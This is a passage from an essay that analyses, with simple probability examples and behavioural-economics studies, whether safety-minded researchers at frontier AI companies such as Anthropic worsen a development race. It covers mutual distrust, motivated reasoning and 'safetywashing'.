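Staff at several companies can each believe that their own company is the careful one. Suppose there are three companies, each with a one-in-three chance of leading. At each, a group of researchers believes that the risk is 10 per cent if their own company leads and 20 per cent if either rival does. By joining, each group would raise its company's chance of leading by one percentage point, taking half a point from each rival, but would also add 0.05 points of risk by speeding up the race. Each group expects its company's better chance of leading to reduce the risk by 0.1 points, for a net reduction of 0.05 points, so all three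 join.

Their efforts to get ahead cancel out. Each company gains one point from its own recruits and loses half a point from each rival's recruits, so its chance of leading is still one in three. But the recruits still speed up development, which makes the risk 0.15 points higher than if all three groups had stayed away. This is true whichever company is really the most careful, and it doesn't require anyone to be greedy.

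None of the groups would now leave on its own. Each believes that leaving would add 0.1 points of risk by helping careless rivals and remove only 0.05 by slowing the race. If all three left together, the risk would fall by 0.15. Sincere altruists can therefore get stuck much as the profit-seekers in race models do, though in their case the cause is their low opinion of one another.

Zarkesh thinks something like this has happened. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and producing models whose outputs Chinese developers could use to train their own. He also thinks the company's distrust of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. If he is right about the distrust, the example understates the damage it does, because distrust also makes it harder for the groups to agree to leave together.

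### Whether the belief is too convenient

People who accept the argument for leading AI development can keep an exciting job and valuable shares without feeling guilty. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains how people might keep such a belief even if it is false. People value some beliefs because they provide comfort or motivation. They protect these beliefs by avoiding unwelcome information, explaining it away or forgetting it, and they do this more readily when being wrong would do them little harm.

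A researcher who is wrong about AI could do great harm to everyone, but little of that harm would fall on her. If her work raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and she values her own life at $10 million, her expected loss is $10,000, probably far less than her stock is worth. Only concern for other people gives her a strong reason to find out whether she is wrong.

Experiments show that a stake in the outcome can shift people's judgement even when they are trying to be accurate. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One member of each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each could earn a bonus by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 more than defendants when they knew their roles before reading, but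 about $6,900 more when they learned their roles afterwards. The pairs also had to negotiate a settlement, and 28 per cent failed when they knew their roles first, compared with 6 per cent when they did not.

Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2020) found something similar among advisers who earned a commission for recommending one of two investments. The advisers recommended that investment more often if they learned about the commission before assessing the investments rather than afterwards. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues (2022) studied competitive debaters, whom the organisers assigned to a side at random. The debaters came to believe more in their assigned side. The same might happen to a chief executive who spends years explaining why his company must lead.

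Participants in these experiments had far less to gain than someone with a share in a frontier AI company, and much less time to think. But the results are a reason to ask whether AI researchers studied the evidence before they had anything to gain from a particular conclusion.

Many had at least become afraid by then. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, notes that people in the field have been writing about AI killing everyone since the mid-2000s, long before there was big money in AI. More recently, Carlsmith spent almost seven years investigating AI risk for a charitable funder before he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

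The belief that Anthropic should push ahead does less well on this test. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The fear of AI came before the money, but the most convenient conclusion from it developed while the company was becoming enormously valuable. The change may have been reasonable, since rivals were advancing too, but the early fear doesn't show that money played no part in it.

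To be comfortable in the job, a researcher who fears advanced AI needs to believe that her company reduces the danger, which is easier if she thinks its rivals are reckless. Zarkesh describes this incentive at Anthropic, where staff would find it harder to justify their own acceleration of AI if they became more charitable about OpenAI. He says he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. This is only one person's account, and someone who has resigned also has a reason to believe that resigning was right.

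Colleagues can make such beliefs harder to question. In *Groupthink* (2013), Bénabou shows that denial can spread through an organisation when other people's denial makes the truth more painful to face. A researcher has a reason to look for good evidence of harm if her colleagues would stop once they saw it, but if they would carry on regardless, looking may only distress her. Amodei gives his staff a shared outlook through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Zarkesh used to describe the culture as a "hive mind". A company can evidently encourage staff to talk about extinction while leaving its view of competitors largely unexamined.

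Many staff would answer that they want a slowdown as long as everyone slows down. Marks says many are desperate for one, and more than a thousand signed "Pacing the Frontier". This is a good reply, since someone who used the race only as an excuse would not want it to end. But it is easier to support a slowdown in general than a rule that puts one's own employer at a disadvantage. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which might serve as a measure for pacing the industry. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch but notes that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favour it. He worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to every proposal and be unable to tell whether they come from self-interest.

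A convenient belief can still be true, but bias makes a person's belief weaker evidence. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic makes the world safer. Among unbiased staff, 90 per cent might believe this if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, so hearing it from one of them should raise the outsiders' estimate to 90 per cent. If shares and friendships would lead 60 per cent of staff to believe it even when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent. Outsiders would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on what staff believe, such as how often each company's models cause accidents.

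### Lending respectability to a race

A researcher could be right about her own contribution and still help a dangerous project by appearing to approve of it. Critics within the safety community call this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing by polluting companies. A well-known safety team helps a company recruit conscientious people and may persuade politicians that the experts have the risks under control.

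People who fear advanced AI but still build it usually say that a company without them would be worse. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent without a safety team and 18 per cent with one, and that a strict law would cut it to 5 per cent either way. Without the team, the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, so the overall risk is 15.5 per cent. If the team's reassuring presence lowers the chance of the law to 25 per cent, the overall risk falls to 14.75 per cent, but if it lowers the chance to 15 per cent, the risk rises to about 16 per cent. In this example, the team reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the law's chances by less than about 11 percentage points.

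The answer is also only a claim that one company is better than the alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that the best available company can still fall short of what the situation requires. Someone who accepts that might reasonably work for Anthropic while campaigning for laws that would stop it.

Safety staff affect the chance of a law partly through what they say in public. A researcher who discusses promising techniques on podcasts, but never mentions that she would rather everyone stopped, may leave listeners thinking that the AI race is under control. Hubinger and Marks did state that preference publicly. Olson reports that Coxon's post received nearly 150 million views and that Hubinger's agreement caused much of the uproar. Their support was influential because they still worked at an AI company, so staying may have made them more useful to the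 effort to slow AI development.

Companies can limit this kind of influence by deciding who may speak to journalists, and an employee who wants to keep her place in important meetings has a reason to be tactful. If she keeps quiet for years to have influence later, outsiders can't tell her from someone who approves.

A mass resignation by safety researchers would send a clearer message, since politicians would want to know why they had left. But it would damage the companies less than it sounds. They would mainly lose the research that doesn't help sell products, because staff with no particular fear of AI would continue the work that does, and could truthfully call it alignment research.
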